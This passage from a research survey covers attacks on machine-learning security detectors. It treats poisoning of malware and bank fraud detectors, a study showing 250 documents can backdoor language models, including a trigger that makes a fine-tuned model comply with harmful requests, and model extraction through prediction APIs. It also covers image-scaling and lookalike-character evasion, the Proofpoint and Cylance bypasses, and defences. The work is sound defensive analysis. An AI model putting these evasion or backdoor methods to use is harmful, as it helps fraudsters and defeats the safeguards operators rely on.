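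Part of that gap may come from the poisoning rate, which was 4 per cent for the Windows models and between 0.1 and 0.2 per cent for the Android ones. A closer comparison is with an ordinary trigger, which protects all malware, on the same Android data. MNTD detected that backdoor with an AUC of 0.96, so selectivity probably does hide a backdoor from MNTD.

Other defences also failed. Neural Cleanse searches for a small change that would turn every input into the target class, but no such change exists for a selective backdoor. It was also designed for models with many classes, whereas a malware detector has two. STRIP mixes an input with many clean ones and checks whether the verdict stays unusually constant. STRIP had an AUC of 0.80 against the ordinary trigger and did no better than guessing against the selective one.

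None of these defences was designed for selective triggers. Yang and colleagues suggest searching for a separate trigger in each malware family, but point out that a malware author could divide his malware into smaller groups and give each its own trigger. They also suggest removing features specific to one family, which would leave the trigger fewer features to combine with. They tested neither idea. They also split the apps at random rather than by date, so the triggered malware came from the same period as the training data. In a real attack, the trigger would need to work with malware written after the next retraining.

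### Frauds that the bank learns from

A thief can unintentionally poison a bank's model if the bank misses the fraudulent transfers and later trains the model on them as legitimate. Paladini and colleagues designed an attack that exploits this. Three of the group also worked on the earlier evasion attack on an Italian bank's data.

As in the earlier study, the thief has malware on his victims' devices and tests each transfer on a substitute model trained on older transfers from the same bank. Here he has 30 victims, and he lowers each amount until the substitute accepts it. If the bank's detector catches a transfer, he loses that victim. If it doesn't, the transfer is recorded as legitimate in the data the bank uses to retrain the detector every week or two, and he tries larger amounts. The simulation covers two months.

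The table shows the average amount stolen across three versions of the attack, from cautious to greedy. In the limited-knowledge case, the thief doesn't know which features, algorithm or training data the bank uses.

| Detector | Limited knowledge (€ thousand) | The same, with defence | Full knowledge (€ thousand) | The same, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 55 | 4 | 294 | 89 |
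| Random forest with anomaly detector | 53 | 49 | 274 | 207 |
| XGBoost | 187 | 1 | 424 | 102 |
| Logistic regression | 256 | 63 | 673 | 295 |
| Neural network | 267 | 114 | 502 | 326 |
| Support vector machine | 291 | 25 | 920 | 247 |

When the attacker had limited knowledge, the frauds that poisoned the records made up only one or two in every 10,000 transfers. The detectors were set to be very sensitive and flagged between 4 and 9 per cent of honest transfers, a share that few banks could check. A bank with a more practical threshold would let more of the frauds through.

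It is less clear how much of the theft was due to poisoning. The amounts stolen rose by 21 to 128 per cent a week, but the thief was deliberately raising them. Accepted frauds also change the totals and averages in the customer's history, so after one payment to the thief's account the next looks less unusual, even to a model that has never been retrained. The published results do not include a comparison with a frozen model, which would separate this effect from poisoning. Weekly and fortnightly retraining gave broadly similar losses. The main exception was the neural network facing a thief with full knowledge, where weekly retraining nearly doubled the losses in some runs.

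This attack also differs from a backdoor in that it has no trigger the thief can use to get an arbitrary payment accepted. Each accepted fraud slightly shifts the boundary between "fraud" and "legitimate" for transfers close to the habits of the customers he is robbing. Another thief who behaved in the same way could benefit too. The effect should fade if he stops, because these models give more weight to newer transfers.

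The survey *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment on insurance claims in which randomly flipping 5 per cent of the labels cut the share of fraud detected from 88 to 47 per cent. An attacker would need write access to the insurer's records to do this, and would help every other fraudster as much as himself. An insurer that kept a small set of carefully checked claims would notice the drop as soon as it tested the new model on them, but the same test would miss a backdoor.

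The defence in the table is a form of adversarial training. Before each retraining, the bank takes real transfers and changes the details a thief cannot easily imitate, such as the recipient and the internet connection, while keeping the amount and time. It labels the altered transfers that its current model accepts as legitimate as fraud and adds them to the training set. This almost ended thefts by a thief with limited knowledge when the bank used XGBoost, but made almost no difference with the random forest and anomaly detector. Across the six detectors, false alarms rose by 13 to 83 per cent.

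Paladini and colleagues also tested the defence against a thief who knew about it and had a perfect copy of the retrained model. The detectors never caught him, but he stole 24 to 76 per cent less, because fewer of his transfers would have passed and he held back the rest. Filtering out unusual transfers before training did not help consistently, since these frauds imitate the customer's own habits. With that filter, losses to a thief with limited knowledge ranged from 19 per cent lower to 46 per cent higher. The researchers attributed this variation to the random choice of victims, so differences of that size elsewhere in their results could also be due to chance.

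The simulation assumes that the bank protects a victim only after its own detector catches a fraud, but someone who has lost several thousand euros will often notice within two months and report it. The bank could therefore wait before adding a transfer to its training data as legitimate. If 80 per cent of victims complained within 30 days, a 30-day wait would keep four-fifths of the poison out of the training set. The model would be a month behind on honest customers' new habits, although the bank could still train on confirmed frauds at once. Paladini and colleagues did not test a delay. Waiting would not stop the poisoning in the malware experiments, which uses harmless programs, because their labels are correct and no later complaint will change them.

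### How many poisoned examples it takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that poisoning a language model takes a nearly constant number of documents, whatever their share of the training data. Most of these studies give the amount of poison as a share. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. Some of the documents contained a trigger followed by gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally otherwise. With 100, the attack failed. For the largest model, the 250 documents were 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

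The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a trained model to a task. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples needed hardly changed when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

The toy detector suggests why, since clean pages don't change the weight of the footer string, however many there are. In a language model, though, a backdoor that switched the model from English to German slowly weakened when Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text alone.

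How practical it is to poison a malware detector depends largely on whether the same holds there. Severi and colleagues say that a commercial detector needs tens to hundreds of millions of training files. If an attacker has to supply 1 per cent of them, that is at least 100,000 programs, probably far more than he could submit unnoticed. If the 6,000 files from the experiment are enough at any scale, a small group could carry out the attack. Neither malware study varied the amount of clean data while keeping the number of poisoned files fixed, so they do not answer the question. The share of poisoned files may matter more for malware detectors than for language models, because the language-model triggers did not occur in clean text, while the blended Windows trigger occurs in many ordinary programs. Each additional clean file that contains part of the trigger can weaken the backdoor.

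The figure of 250 documents also can't be applied directly to a spam or phishing filter built on a language model. An attacker who plants documents on the web poisons the general model, long before a mail provider adapts it. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the realistic further training such models receive. Their web-text backdoors produced gibberish or German, not a verdict of "legitimate". Gibberish could still help a scammer if the mail system delivers a message whenever the filter returns no readable verdict, but the operator can prevent that by holding such messages for review.

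The fine-tuning experiment resembles an email filter more closely, because the trigger reversed a decision. It suggests that a provider with 100,000 labelled emails may be no safer than one with 1,000 if the same number of poisoned emails reaches both. But the attacker in that experiment also wrote the wrong answers for the model to learn. A scammer would have to get scams containing the trigger labelled as legitimate, or rely on harmless emails containing the trigger, which the experiment did not test.

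### What the attacker must control

The attacks need very different kinds of access.

| Attack | Access to the training | What else the attacker needs | Poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor by an outside training company | The whole process | A way to present the trigger later | No fixed limit |
| Face recognition with a worn accessory | Some of the training pictures | To appear before the camera | Varies |
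| Trigger for Windows malware | Harmless programs that the vendor collects | The list of features and a substitute model | 1,500 to 24,000 files |
| Trigger for one author's Android malware | Harmless apps that the vendor collects | The list of features and similar data | About 100 apps |
| Retraining on undetected fraud | Transfers from customers' accounts | Victims' histories and older data from the bank | 1 or 2 in 10,000 transfers |
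| Random label flipping | Write access to the labels | Nothing | 5 per cent of labels |
| Language-model backdoor | Documents that the developer collects | A way to put the trigger in the input | 250 documents |

In theory, a phisher could copy the malware attacks fairly cheaply. If a domain costs £10, 250 harmless sites with the same footer cost £2,500. He would have to keep them online until the vendor collected them, without knowing whether it had, and then wait for the vendor to retrain its model at an unknown date. The extra effort compared with blurring a logo makes sense only if the trigger protects many pages for a long time.

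Operators can make it harder to plant poisoned examples by recording where each training example came from (its provenance). A vendor that accepted no more than 20 training pages from any one hosting account would force this phisher to open 13 accounts, each of which costs money and leaves another trace. The limit would also exclude some legitimate pages from large hosting companies.

Provenance is less useful when the model is already poisoned on delivery, because a digital signature on an update would prove who sent it but not what data it was trained on. *Cyber-Financial Contagion* (2026), which models how an attack on a supplier of AI services might spread through the banking system, assumes that banks will find it hard to recognise a poisoned update once it has passed the supplier's own checks. This is a scenario, not an experiment, but it is consistent with the results with MNTD and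 with the cryptographic backdoors that no efficient test can find.

A bank could still run its previous model alongside the new one and review the payments they classify differently. If the old model has no backdoor, it will still flag fraud that the trigger hides from the new one, so the bank does not have to find the trigger in advance. But the models will also classify many legitimate payments differently, because the bank bought the update to change some classifications, and the old model will become less useful as fraud changes.

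## Extracting a detector's features in the laboratory and against commercial products

Many of the attackers in these experiments already knew roughly what the detector measured. Those who poisoned malware detectors had the list of features, and the one who stole from an Italian bank's customers had old transfers on which to train a substitute model. An outsider has to learn what the detector measures from its outputs, and how quickly he can do so depends mostly on how much information each output contains.

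### Copying the toy detector

If the toy phishing detector returns its probability p, the thief can convert it back to the logit s:

s = ln(p/(1 − p)).

He submits one page with none of the three features, then one page for each feature.

| Test page | Probability returned | Logit | What the thief learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suspicious features | 0.0293 | −3.5 | The bias is −3.5 |
| New domain only | 0.1824 | −1.5 | The domain weight is −1.5 + 3.5 = 2.0 |
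| Mismatched brand only | 0.2689 | −1.0 | The brand weight is −1.0 + 3.5 = 2.5 |
| Login form only | 0.0759 | −2.5 | The form weight is −2.5 + 3.5 = 1.0 |

After these four queries, the thief can calculate the score of any page without submitting it. Stealing a linear detector with 1,000 features would take 1,001 queries.

A real phisher might have trouble with the first page, because it needs an old domain, but he could put all his test pages on new domains. Three queries would then give him the brand weight, the form weight and the sum of the bias and the domain weight, which is −1.5. He couldn't split that sum, but he wouldn't need to, since his phishing page will also have a new domain.

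Rounding the probabilities hardly protects the weights. Rounded to two decimal places, the answers are 0.03, 0.18, 0.27 and 0.08, and the thief estimates the weights as 1.96, 2.48 and 1.03. Rounded to one decimal place, the first answer is 0.0, which has no finite logit, so the thief would have to choose other test pages.

If the detector returns only "blocked" or "allowed", he can't work out the weights, because a detector with weights of 1, 2 and 1 that blocked every page scoring 3 or more would give the same verdicts for all eight combinations of the three features. But he can still learn from the verdicts that the detector never blocks a page without a mismatched brand. That is enough to get his page through, so evading a detector can be much easier than copying it.

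### Copying models through prediction services

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, tried this attack on the kind of model that cloud companies host for a small fee per prediction. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML all returned precise probabilities at the time. Copying a two-class logistic regression took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every test input. At Google's prices, a copy would have cost less than ten cents.

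Tramèr and colleagues then attacked the live services of Amazon and BigML, using models trained in their own accounts as stand-ins for a victim's. Amazon's feature extraction step sorted each number into a range before the model used it. The range boundaries came from the training data, and outsiders could not see them. They found the boundaries by changing one number at a time and noting where the output jumped, and so recovered the feature extractor as well as the model. For a model that predicts income, the whole attack took 1,485 queries and about two and a half minutes, and cost 15 cents.

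To copy a decision tree, where reversing a formula doesn't work, an attacker can use the score to recognise which leaf (the end of a branch) an input has reached. Suppose a tree gives a page a score of 0.91, which stays the same as he tries older domains, then drops to 0.42 at 30 days. He has found that a domain age of 30 days is one of the tree's thresholds. Tramèr and colleagues copied a credit-risk tree with 26 leaves on BigML's service in 1,150 queries. In a local simulation, they copied a spam filter with 219 leaves in 21,808 queries, and the copy agreed with the original on 99.7 per cent of test emails.

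An attacker can find a detector's boundary even if it returns only the verdict, which is the obvious defence. He takes one input that the detector blocks and one that it allows, tests the point halfway between them, and keeps halving the gap. If a detector blocks pages on domains younger than some number of days, ten verdicts are enough to find the exact cut-off anywhere between 0 and 1,024 days. The attacker needs fewer queries if he trains a rough copy of the detector, queries the detector on the inputs that are hardest for the copy to classify, and retrains the copy on the verdicts. The table compares the two situations for the same models.

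| Model | Answer returned | Average queries | Agreement with the original (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Probability | 41 | 100 |
| Logistic regression | Verdict only | 827 | Over 99 |
| Small neural network | Probabilities | 5,410 | Over 99.9 |
| Small neural network | Verdict only | 108,200 | 99.2 |

Hiding the probabilities meant that copying took about twenty times as many queries in both cases, though one person could still send the 827 needed for the logistic regression. Rounding the probabilities was a weaker defence. Rounding to four or five decimal places did not protect models with several classes, and even with two decimal places the attacker did far better than with verdicts alone. However, rounding to three or four decimal places seriously weakened the attack on most of the decision trees.

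These attacks were easier than copying a bank's or a mail provider's detector would be, for several reasons. The services accepted lists of feature values, whereas a phisher has to build a page with the features he wants to test. The models were also small, and Tramèr and colleagues did not attack random forests or other ensembles, which they suspected would be harder to copy and which banks often use. The survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022) adds that solving equations for a model's weights requires knowing its architecture. An attacker who doesn't know it can try each plausible architecture on the same set of answers and keep the one that fits best.

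But an attacker who only wants to evade a detector can use a rough copy of it. Tramèr and colleagues cite work by Papernot and colleagues in which substitutes that agreed with the target about 80 per cent of the time produced adversarial examples that also fooled the target. Larger systems can be copied too. *Case Studies Page*, a collection of incidents from a public project called the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, describes how a group at the University of California, Berkeley, trained an imitation of commercial translation services on their public output. Sentences designed to confuse the imitation also caused errors in Google's and Systran's translators.

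An intruder may not need to query a detector to learn its features. When Microsoft's test team attacked an internal service, it used a valid account to find the model file and the training data, then searched for adversarial examples offline. Finding these files would probably be the easiest way for an insider, or a criminal with a stolen password, to learn a detector's features.

### Pictures that change when they shrink

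An attacker who knows how the feature extractor works can sometimes mislead it so badly that the model cannot classify the input correctly. Image-recognition networks usually accept pictures of one fixed size, often 224 by 224 pixels, so the system first shrinks whatever the user uploads. The simplest method keeps one original pixel for each pixel of the small picture and ignores the rest. For an 800 by 600 photograph, that is about a tenth of the pixels. An attacker who knows which pixels are kept can make them form a second picture, while a person looking at the full-size version sees mostly the other nine-tenths.

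In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) automated this attack and found that it worked on the default shrinking methods of three popular machine-learning frameworks, including methods that average several neighbouring pixels. They also tested image-labelling services run by Microsoft, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent, without knowing what size or method each service used to shrink images. Common networks use only a few sizes and methods, so 150 test pictures were enough to cover the likely combinations.

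The main test used 935 photographs of things other than sheep, each altered so that scaling it down would produce a picture of a sheep. The services from Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent labelled every one "sheep" or "goat". Microsoft's service tagged more than 60 per cent of them "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9. The first three companies confirmed the problem and began work on a fix, while Microsoft acknowledged it and discussed possible solutions with the researchers.

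In these cases, the model correctly labels the picture it receives. Apruzzese and colleagues use the attack as an example of fooling a machine-learning system without fooling its model. Adversarial training would therefore not help much, and the same altered picture can work on any model that shrinks images in the same way. The attack can also help poison training data, because a person checking the data would see a correctly labelled sheep while the model would learn from a picture of a wolf.

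The services in this experiment labelled everyday objects, and Xiao and colleagues had no evidence that anyone had used the attack maliciously. An identity check that accepts uploaded photographs of documents might be vulnerable, since the applicant controls the file. A phishing detector that takes its own screenshots is a harder target because the detector's operator chooses their size.

The problem also seems easier to fix than most adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Preprocessing* (2020), Quiring and colleagues traced it to how shrinking methods sample and average pixels, and proposed a defence that they say prevents every form of the attack. *Decamouflage* (2020) argues that this defence is incompatible with existing shrinking methods and can lower image quality, and proposes detecting altered pictures instead. Xiao and colleagues had earlier suggested comparing a picture's colours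 before and after shrinking. In one example, the similarity was 0.96 for the original photograph and 0.50 for the altered one. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) reports better detection methods and considers attacks that alter only part of a picture, which seem likely to change the overall colours less.

An operator can also show human reviewers the shrunken picture that the model received, because a reviewer who sees only the original might dismiss the model's answer as an inexplicable mistake.

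### Words that look the same but are not

Text filters have a similar weakness, because a filter processes character codes while the recipient sees the shapes a mail program displays. The Latin letter "a" and the Cyrillic letter "а" look identical in most fonts but have different codes, and some characters have no visible shape. A word can therefore look normal to the recipient but be unknown to the filter.

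The effect depends on the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into pieces for the model. It has a fixed vocabulary in which a common word is usually one piece, and it breaks an unfamiliar string into several fragments. Suppose a simple spam filter adds 2.0 to an email's logit for the word "password", and a scam containing the word has a logit of 1.2, or a 77 per cent probability of being spam. If a foreign letter makes the tokeniser split the word into fragments with weights near zero, the logit drops to −0.8 and the probability to 31 per cent. A filter that adds up word weights can't recognise the split word, though a large language model may still do so from the fragments and the rest of the sentence.

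Misspelling a telling word also hides it from the filter, but people notice spelling mistakes, as participants did in the user study of altered phishing pages. Replacing a letter with one that looks identical should avoid this problem.

The usual defence is normalisation, which replaces variants of a character with one standard form before the tokeniser runs. The standard procedures convert the wide letters used in East Asian typesetting to ordinary ones, but leave the Cyrillic "а" alone because it is a separate letter, and replacing it everywhere would corrupt legitimate Russian mail. A better approach is to look for words that mix alphabets, which are rare in legitimate mail. The filter can then treat the substitution itself as a suspicious feature, though it will occasionally flag a brand name or a language lesson.

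An operator could also convert the displayed message to an image and recognise the words by their shapes, as a person does. This removes the difference between codes and shapes, but a scammer could respond by blurring the words, like the thief with the bank's logo.

### Proofpoint and Cylance

In 2019, researchers Will Pearce and Nick Landers used model extraction against a commercial email filter, Proofpoint's Email Protection. The filter wrote spam scores into each message's header, a block of technical information that mail programs normally hide. Some customers' mail servers returned undeliverable messages with the scores still attached, so an outsider could collect scores by sending test emails to addresses that did not exist. According to *Case Studies Page*, the researchers trained a copy of the filter on these scores, searched offline for emails that the copy rated well, and used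 what they learned to get malicious emails past the live system.

NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) records the flaw in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) accepts that all versions of the product were affected but rates the severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. It says that the product did not use the copied score, an intermediate value from one spam engine, directly to block mail. Nearly all customers also had a newer engine that adjusted its scoring for each recipient in real time, and Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes. The company advised customers to reject mail to non-existent addresses before it reached a server that might return it. It said they could also remove the scores from the headers without making the filter less effective.

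The second engine is a serious obstacle for an attacker, because an email that gets past the copied engine must also get past one he hasn't studied. The frequent updates may protect less than they seem to. The extractor no longer finds a brand on the thief's page with the blurred logo, so the page would keep its logit of −0.5 and still pass even if the operator changed the brand feature's weight every five minutes. Updates make an exact copy obsolete, but knowing which features matter can remain useful for much longer.

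Cylance sold antivirus software that used machine learning to recognise malware. In 2019, Adi Ashkenazy, Shahar Zini and others at the security firm Skylight studied Cylance's public documentation and turned on detailed logging to see how the software rated files. They found a second model whose favourable rating could override the main model's decision. When they attached pieces of known harmless files to malware, the second model gave the result a favourable rating and the software let it through, although the malicious code had not changed. *Case Studies Page* describes the added text as a universal bypass.

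The second model was probably meant to prevent false alarms about popular programs. The equivalent in the toy detector would be a rule that any page containing enough text from a trusted company's website is safe. The rule might spare the honest start-up repeated false alarms, but the thief could also copy the trusted text.

Attackers can often add harmless material to a file or page more easily than they can remove its malicious parts. A detector resists this padding if added material can never lower its score. The toy detector has this property as long as all its feature weights are positive, and loses it when poisoning gives a footer mark a weight of −3.0. A detector with this property has to ignore real evidence that an input is harmless, so it will flag more harmless inputs.

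Neither test shows that criminals beat the product. Researchers or companies' own test teams carried out eight of the eleven cases in *Case Studies Page*, although the page introduces its collection as evidence that attacks now occur "in-the-wild".

### The 2021 phishing evasion competition

A 2021 competition gives a better idea of how much work it takes to beat unfamiliar detectors. Security companies gave contestants ten phishing pages and access to seven detectors, each of which returned the probability that a page was phishing. Contestants could change a page's HTML but not how the page looked in a browser. For each page, they scored one point per detector that returned a probability below 0.1, so a perfect score was 70. Ties went to the team with the fewest queries.

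Four teams achieved perfect scores. The table shows their queries and the days of their first and last submissions in the 42-day contest, from records that Apruzzese and colleagues analysed and published.

| Place | Queries | Queries per page and detector | First submission | Last submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | 4.6 | Day 31 | Day 42 |
| 2 | 343 | 4.9 | Day 31 | Day 41 |
| 3 | 608 | 8.7 | Day 5 | Day 12 |
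| 4 | 9,982 | 142.6 | Day 17 | Day 42 |

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that query counts are a misleading measure of the effort an attack takes. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, used about half as many queries as the third-placed contestant, who worked alone, but they took 42 days and he took 12. If they worked throughout, they spent 84 person-days to his 12, seven times as much effort. The fourth team probably automated its attack and may have needed little human work for its thousands of queries.

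The difference in effort may be smaller than that, because the winners said they had waited to see how others performed. The organisers recorded submissions but not individual queries, so their records don't show what the winners did before day 31. If the winners started only on the day of their first submission, they spent about 24 person-days, still twice as many as the individual. The rules encouraged this extra effort, since all contestants knew from day 12 that they had to use fewer than 608 queries. The winners said they had considered copying the detectors but decided it would take too many queries. A phisher has no reason to spend a month saving 288 queries unless each one is expensive or risks exposing him.

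The contest was realistic in one important respect, because the altered pages looked the same as the originals and so should deceive the same number of people. But the detectors gave contestants exact probabilities and did not block them for testing, whereas phishers usually get much less feedback.

### Hiding scores, limiting queries and adding layers

Hiding scores is easy and worthwhile, but an operator often can't hide the verdict. Anyone can open an account with a large mail provider, send a draft scam to it and see which folder the message lands in. Some operators also have to explain their decisions. American lenders, for example, must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the refusal, which may reveal some of the features a credit model uses. Honest applicants need this information, so withholding it would harm them.

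Query limits mainly hinder attackers who rely on automation. If each account could make 100 queries a day, the fourth-placed team in the phishing contest would have needed 100 days with one account, or five days with 20. The winners, who used 320 queries, would have needed four days with one account. A limit low enough to stop them would also inconvenience a company that checks hundreds of links a day. Limits do not work on software that runs on the attacker's own computer, because the attacker can test it as often as they like.

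An operator can instead look for signs that someone is testing the detector, such as a series of nearly identical files. In a 2020 malware competition, Quiring and colleagues submitted a defence that combined this check with a learned detector and a list of known malware patterns. It won the defensive round by stopping 77 per cent of the malware that contestants sent. But Ceschin and colleagues, who won the attacking round, got all 50 of their samples past every detector, including this one, by hiding the malware inside other programs, a simple technique that needed no gradients.

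The protection gained by adding layers depends on how the system combines their verdicts. Suppose three independent layers each miss 20 per cent of phishing pages. If any layer can block a page, only 0.8 per cent of phishing pages get through, compared with 49 per cent if any layer can approve a page and override the others, as Cylance's second model could. Letting any layer block a page also increases false alarms. If each layer wrongly flags 0.4 per cent of legitimate pages, the system flags about 1.2 per cent.

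However, layers that examine the same evidence are not independent. In the phishing contest, the winners submitted nine pages on the last day, and all nine got past all seven detectors. Layers should do better if they examine different evidence, as Facebook's do by checking an account's behaviour as well as its posts. A phisher who has learned to disguise his HTML would then also have to make a new domain look old, or make an automated account behave like a person.

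## What logs and measurements of live systems show

Records of real attacks are the best evidence of how phishers and spammers deal with detectors they cannot query freely, but most of these records show only attempts. A blurred logo in a log shows that somebody altered the logo, perhaps to get past a detector. An analyst needs further evidence to show that the blur changed the model's classification, that the page then reached a customer, or that the customer typed in a password.

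### A hundred phishing pages from July 2022

After finding only a handful of relevant reports in a public database of AI failures, Apruzzese and colleagues searched for adversarial examples in the logs of a commercial phishing detector that sends uncertain pages to analysts. The detector combines several image classifiers, including one that matches logos to brands and one that looks for input forms. The search covered the 40 domains that phishers imitated most in July 2022. The detector analysed hundreds of thousands of inputs that month and marked 9,174 as uncertain.

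Two of the researchers independently reviewed the screenshots for possible adversarial examples, stopping when they had 100, after 4,600 screenshots. The detector had trouble with the other 4,500 because they were unlike anything in its training data. Some showed a brand's new logo, for example, or the changing backgrounds typical of Netflix. The table shows what the phishers had done to the 100 pages.

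| Alteration | Pages |
|---|---|
| Changed the style of the company's name | 25 |
| Blurred the logo | 23 |
| Cropped part of the image | 20 |
| Left out the company's name | 16 |
| Left out the logo | 13 |
| Used a different logo | 12 |
| Stretched the logo | 11 |
| Stacked or repeated forms and images | 10 |
| Added patterns to the background | 8 |
| Disguised the words "log in" | 6 |
| Masked part of the image | 3 |

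The counts add up to 147 because some pages combined several alterations. Many of the alterations interfere with software that reads text from images, and phishers have used such tricks for decades. None of the 100 pages showed signs of a gradient method.

Apruzzese and colleagues are confident that the phishers were guessing, but they admit that they cannot prove it from a page and that only the phishers could say for certain. The researchers also checked the pages by eye, which is a poor way to find changes designed to be invisible, although they might have become suspicious of an ordinary-looking page that the detector had trouble classifying.

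The sample also leaves out pages with very high or very low probabilities. Suppose the toy phishing detector sent analysts every page with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7. Analysts would see the thief's page with the blurred logo, at 0.38, but not the page that used a poisoned footer string to get down to 0.12, or a clumsy alteration that left the probability at 0.88. A success rate therefore cannot be calculated from the study, and the sample would miss the most successful attacks.

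As a rough estimate, the month's total would be about 200 pages if the unexamined half of the uncertain pages resembled the examined half. That is at most one in every thousand inputs, but the inputs presumably included many legitimate pages, so the figure is not a share of phishing pages.

An uncertain verdict is also different from a miss. In one month, the detector referred more than 9,000 pages to analysts because its verdict on them was uncertain. Yuan, Hao and colleagues, whose user study used 28 of the 100 pages, call these false negatives. The original study does not support this, since the detector did not pass the pages and most of those examined were merely unusual. Reaching the analysts' queue is at best a partial success for a phisher, though it may still help, since the page only has to survive until enough victims have visited it.

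Participants in the user study recognised these pages as phishing more often than they recognised ordinary phishing pages. This may be because the text was badly written rather than because the logos were altered. Of 594 comments on the pages, 22 per cent mentioned the text and 9 per cent mentioned the logo.

### What a blocked spammer learns

A phisher can check whether a page is on a blocklist, but a spammer on Facebook gets vaguer feedback because any of four layers could have stopped the spam. These layers check automation, access, activity and content. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom works for Facebook's owner, Meta, give some detail on each. The automation layer covers automated reading as well as posting, and it also checks visitors who haven't logged in. The access layer looks for stolen access tokens as well as fake and hijacked accounts. The activity layer examines an account's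 connections to other users, its mix of actions and how quickly it acts.

Most academic attacks target the kind of deep-learning models that Facebook uses mainly in its last layer of defense, which looks for forbidden content such as nudity, hate speech or gun sales. Facebook treats that layer as a last resort and expects it to catch mostly small-scale violations by real users. A spammer whose image fools the nudity detector every time could still fail because his account looks fake.

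The layers also share information. If the access layer finds an account suspicious but not suspicious enough to block, it can lower the number of posts the account may make, and the activity layer may then stop the spammer sooner than it would stop another user. If a spammer responds to a block by blurring his image, opening a new account and posting more slowly, and the next post stays up, he doesn't know which change helped. To find out, he would have to test each change separately, and repeat each test several times because Facebook may respond differently to identical posts. At five attempts per change, that could use up 15 accounts.

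All this comes from the operator's own description, which has no figures on how much spam each layer stops or misses.

Some criminals can buy the feedback that operators withhold. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, an account of Google's experience with abuse, describes underground services that test a malicious file against all the antivirus products, and others that disguise files until they pass and offer a warranty. Criminals are therefore optimising against detectors through repeated queries, as the theory of black-box attacks assumes, though Bursztein does not say that the services use machine learning. Antivirus software is easier to test than Facebook's defences because criminals can run a copy on their own computers. Bursztein also points out that limiting queries per account has helped create a market in stolen and fake accounts.

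### Real phishing pages against research detectors

The July 2022 study could find only pages that one detector had marked. Collecting phishing pages from elsewhere and running detectors on all of them also reveals the pages they confidently pass. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* did this with seven research detectors. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, which pools reports from security companies, banks and internet providers, supplied 15.7 million phishing addresses from July 2021 to July 2023. The researchers' crawler reached 6.1 million of the pages before they disappeared. Removing error pages and limiting near-duplicates left 451,514 pages imitating 270 brands.

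The table gives the percentage of phishing pages that six of the detectors each caught. "Known brands" are the 110 brands in the collection that were also on the detectors' reference lists. The last column is the percentage of 2,500 snapshots of popular legitimate sites that each detector wrongly flagged.

| Detector | Known brands, original list | Known brands, updated list | All brands, updated list | Legitimate pages flagged |
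|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhishIntention | 66 | 66 | 53 | 0 |
| Phishpedia | 74 | 88 | 70 | 16 |
| Involution | 81 | 85 | 67 | 4 |
| PhishZoo | 77 | 86 | 86 | 94 |
| VisualPhishNet | 39 | 41 | 41 | 14 |
| EMD | 31 | 31 | 30 | 26 |

PhishZoo had a high detection rate only because it flagged nearly everything. Phishpedia's detection rate rose by 14 percentage points, or about 42,000 pages, after the researchers added only 103 logo images to its list of 3,064. The phishers behind those pages needed no skill at evasion because they had copied a version of a logo that the original list lacked.

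The researchers also examined 6,000 misses by hand, 1,000 from each of the six detectors. Outdated logos accounted for 19 per cent of Phishpedia's misses and 15 per cent of PhishIntention's. Removed logos accounted for 9 and 4 per cent respectively. The study classifies all of these as evasion strategies, which seems too strong. Few phishers are likely to have had these research systems in mind, and some may have changed a colour or a background because they were careless or in a hurry.

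One group of Phishpedia's misses might be evidence of deliberate evasion. In these 206 cases, the detector found the logo on the page and the logo looked right, but its similarity to the genuine logo was too low. In 190 of them, the similarity was between 0.6 and the threshold of 0.83. The researchers suggest that attackers may be learning to stay just below the threshold, as laboratory attacks on logos do. But these scores could also arise without any tuning, because every miss of this kind has to score below 0.83, and a logo that resembles the original would normally not score far below it. A better test would include the pages that Phishpedia caught. If phishers were tuning their logos to the threshold, there should be unusually many scores just below 0.83 and unusually few just above it.

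The collection contains only pages that somebody reported, so it would not include a phishing page that deceived everyone who saw it.

### Altered images in illicit advertising

Intent to evade detection is easier to infer when an alteration makes an advertisement worse. *Stealthy Porn* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2019) studied sexually explicit images that spammers post to promote gambling sites, counterfeit goods and other illicit business. Spammers had covered many of the images with noise or texture, blurred them, or turned them grey to defeat detectors that look for skin colours. Viewers could easily see the damage, which is hard to explain except as an attempt to evade a filter.

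Researchers collected about four million images from two Chinese platforms, Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo. Their program first looked for contact details, which an advertisement must contain, and then examined each part of the image that showed a person separately. This worked because spammers have to leave something recognisable to attract customers. The researchers found more than 4,000 altered advertisements, about one image in a thousand. One campaign had used 1,325 of them.

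When the researchers ran the images through four detectors, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, 35.6 per cent got past all four. This is good evidence that simple distortions fool commercial image classifiers, but the figure overstates how often, because the researchers counted only images that had already got past at least one of the four. If spammers had posted another 4,000 altered images that all four detectors caught, the true figure would be about 18 per cent.

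Some of the advertisements carried unusual QR codes that three common scanning programs could not read. The scanner in WeChat, the messaging app that many of the customers would have used, could read them. Whoever designed the codes had found a way to make them readable to customers but not to a filter, without needing gradient-based methods. The spammers also had to get past other defences, and 1,676 of the roughly 3,550 accounts that spread the images were hijacked legitimate accounts.

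### Hidden text in email

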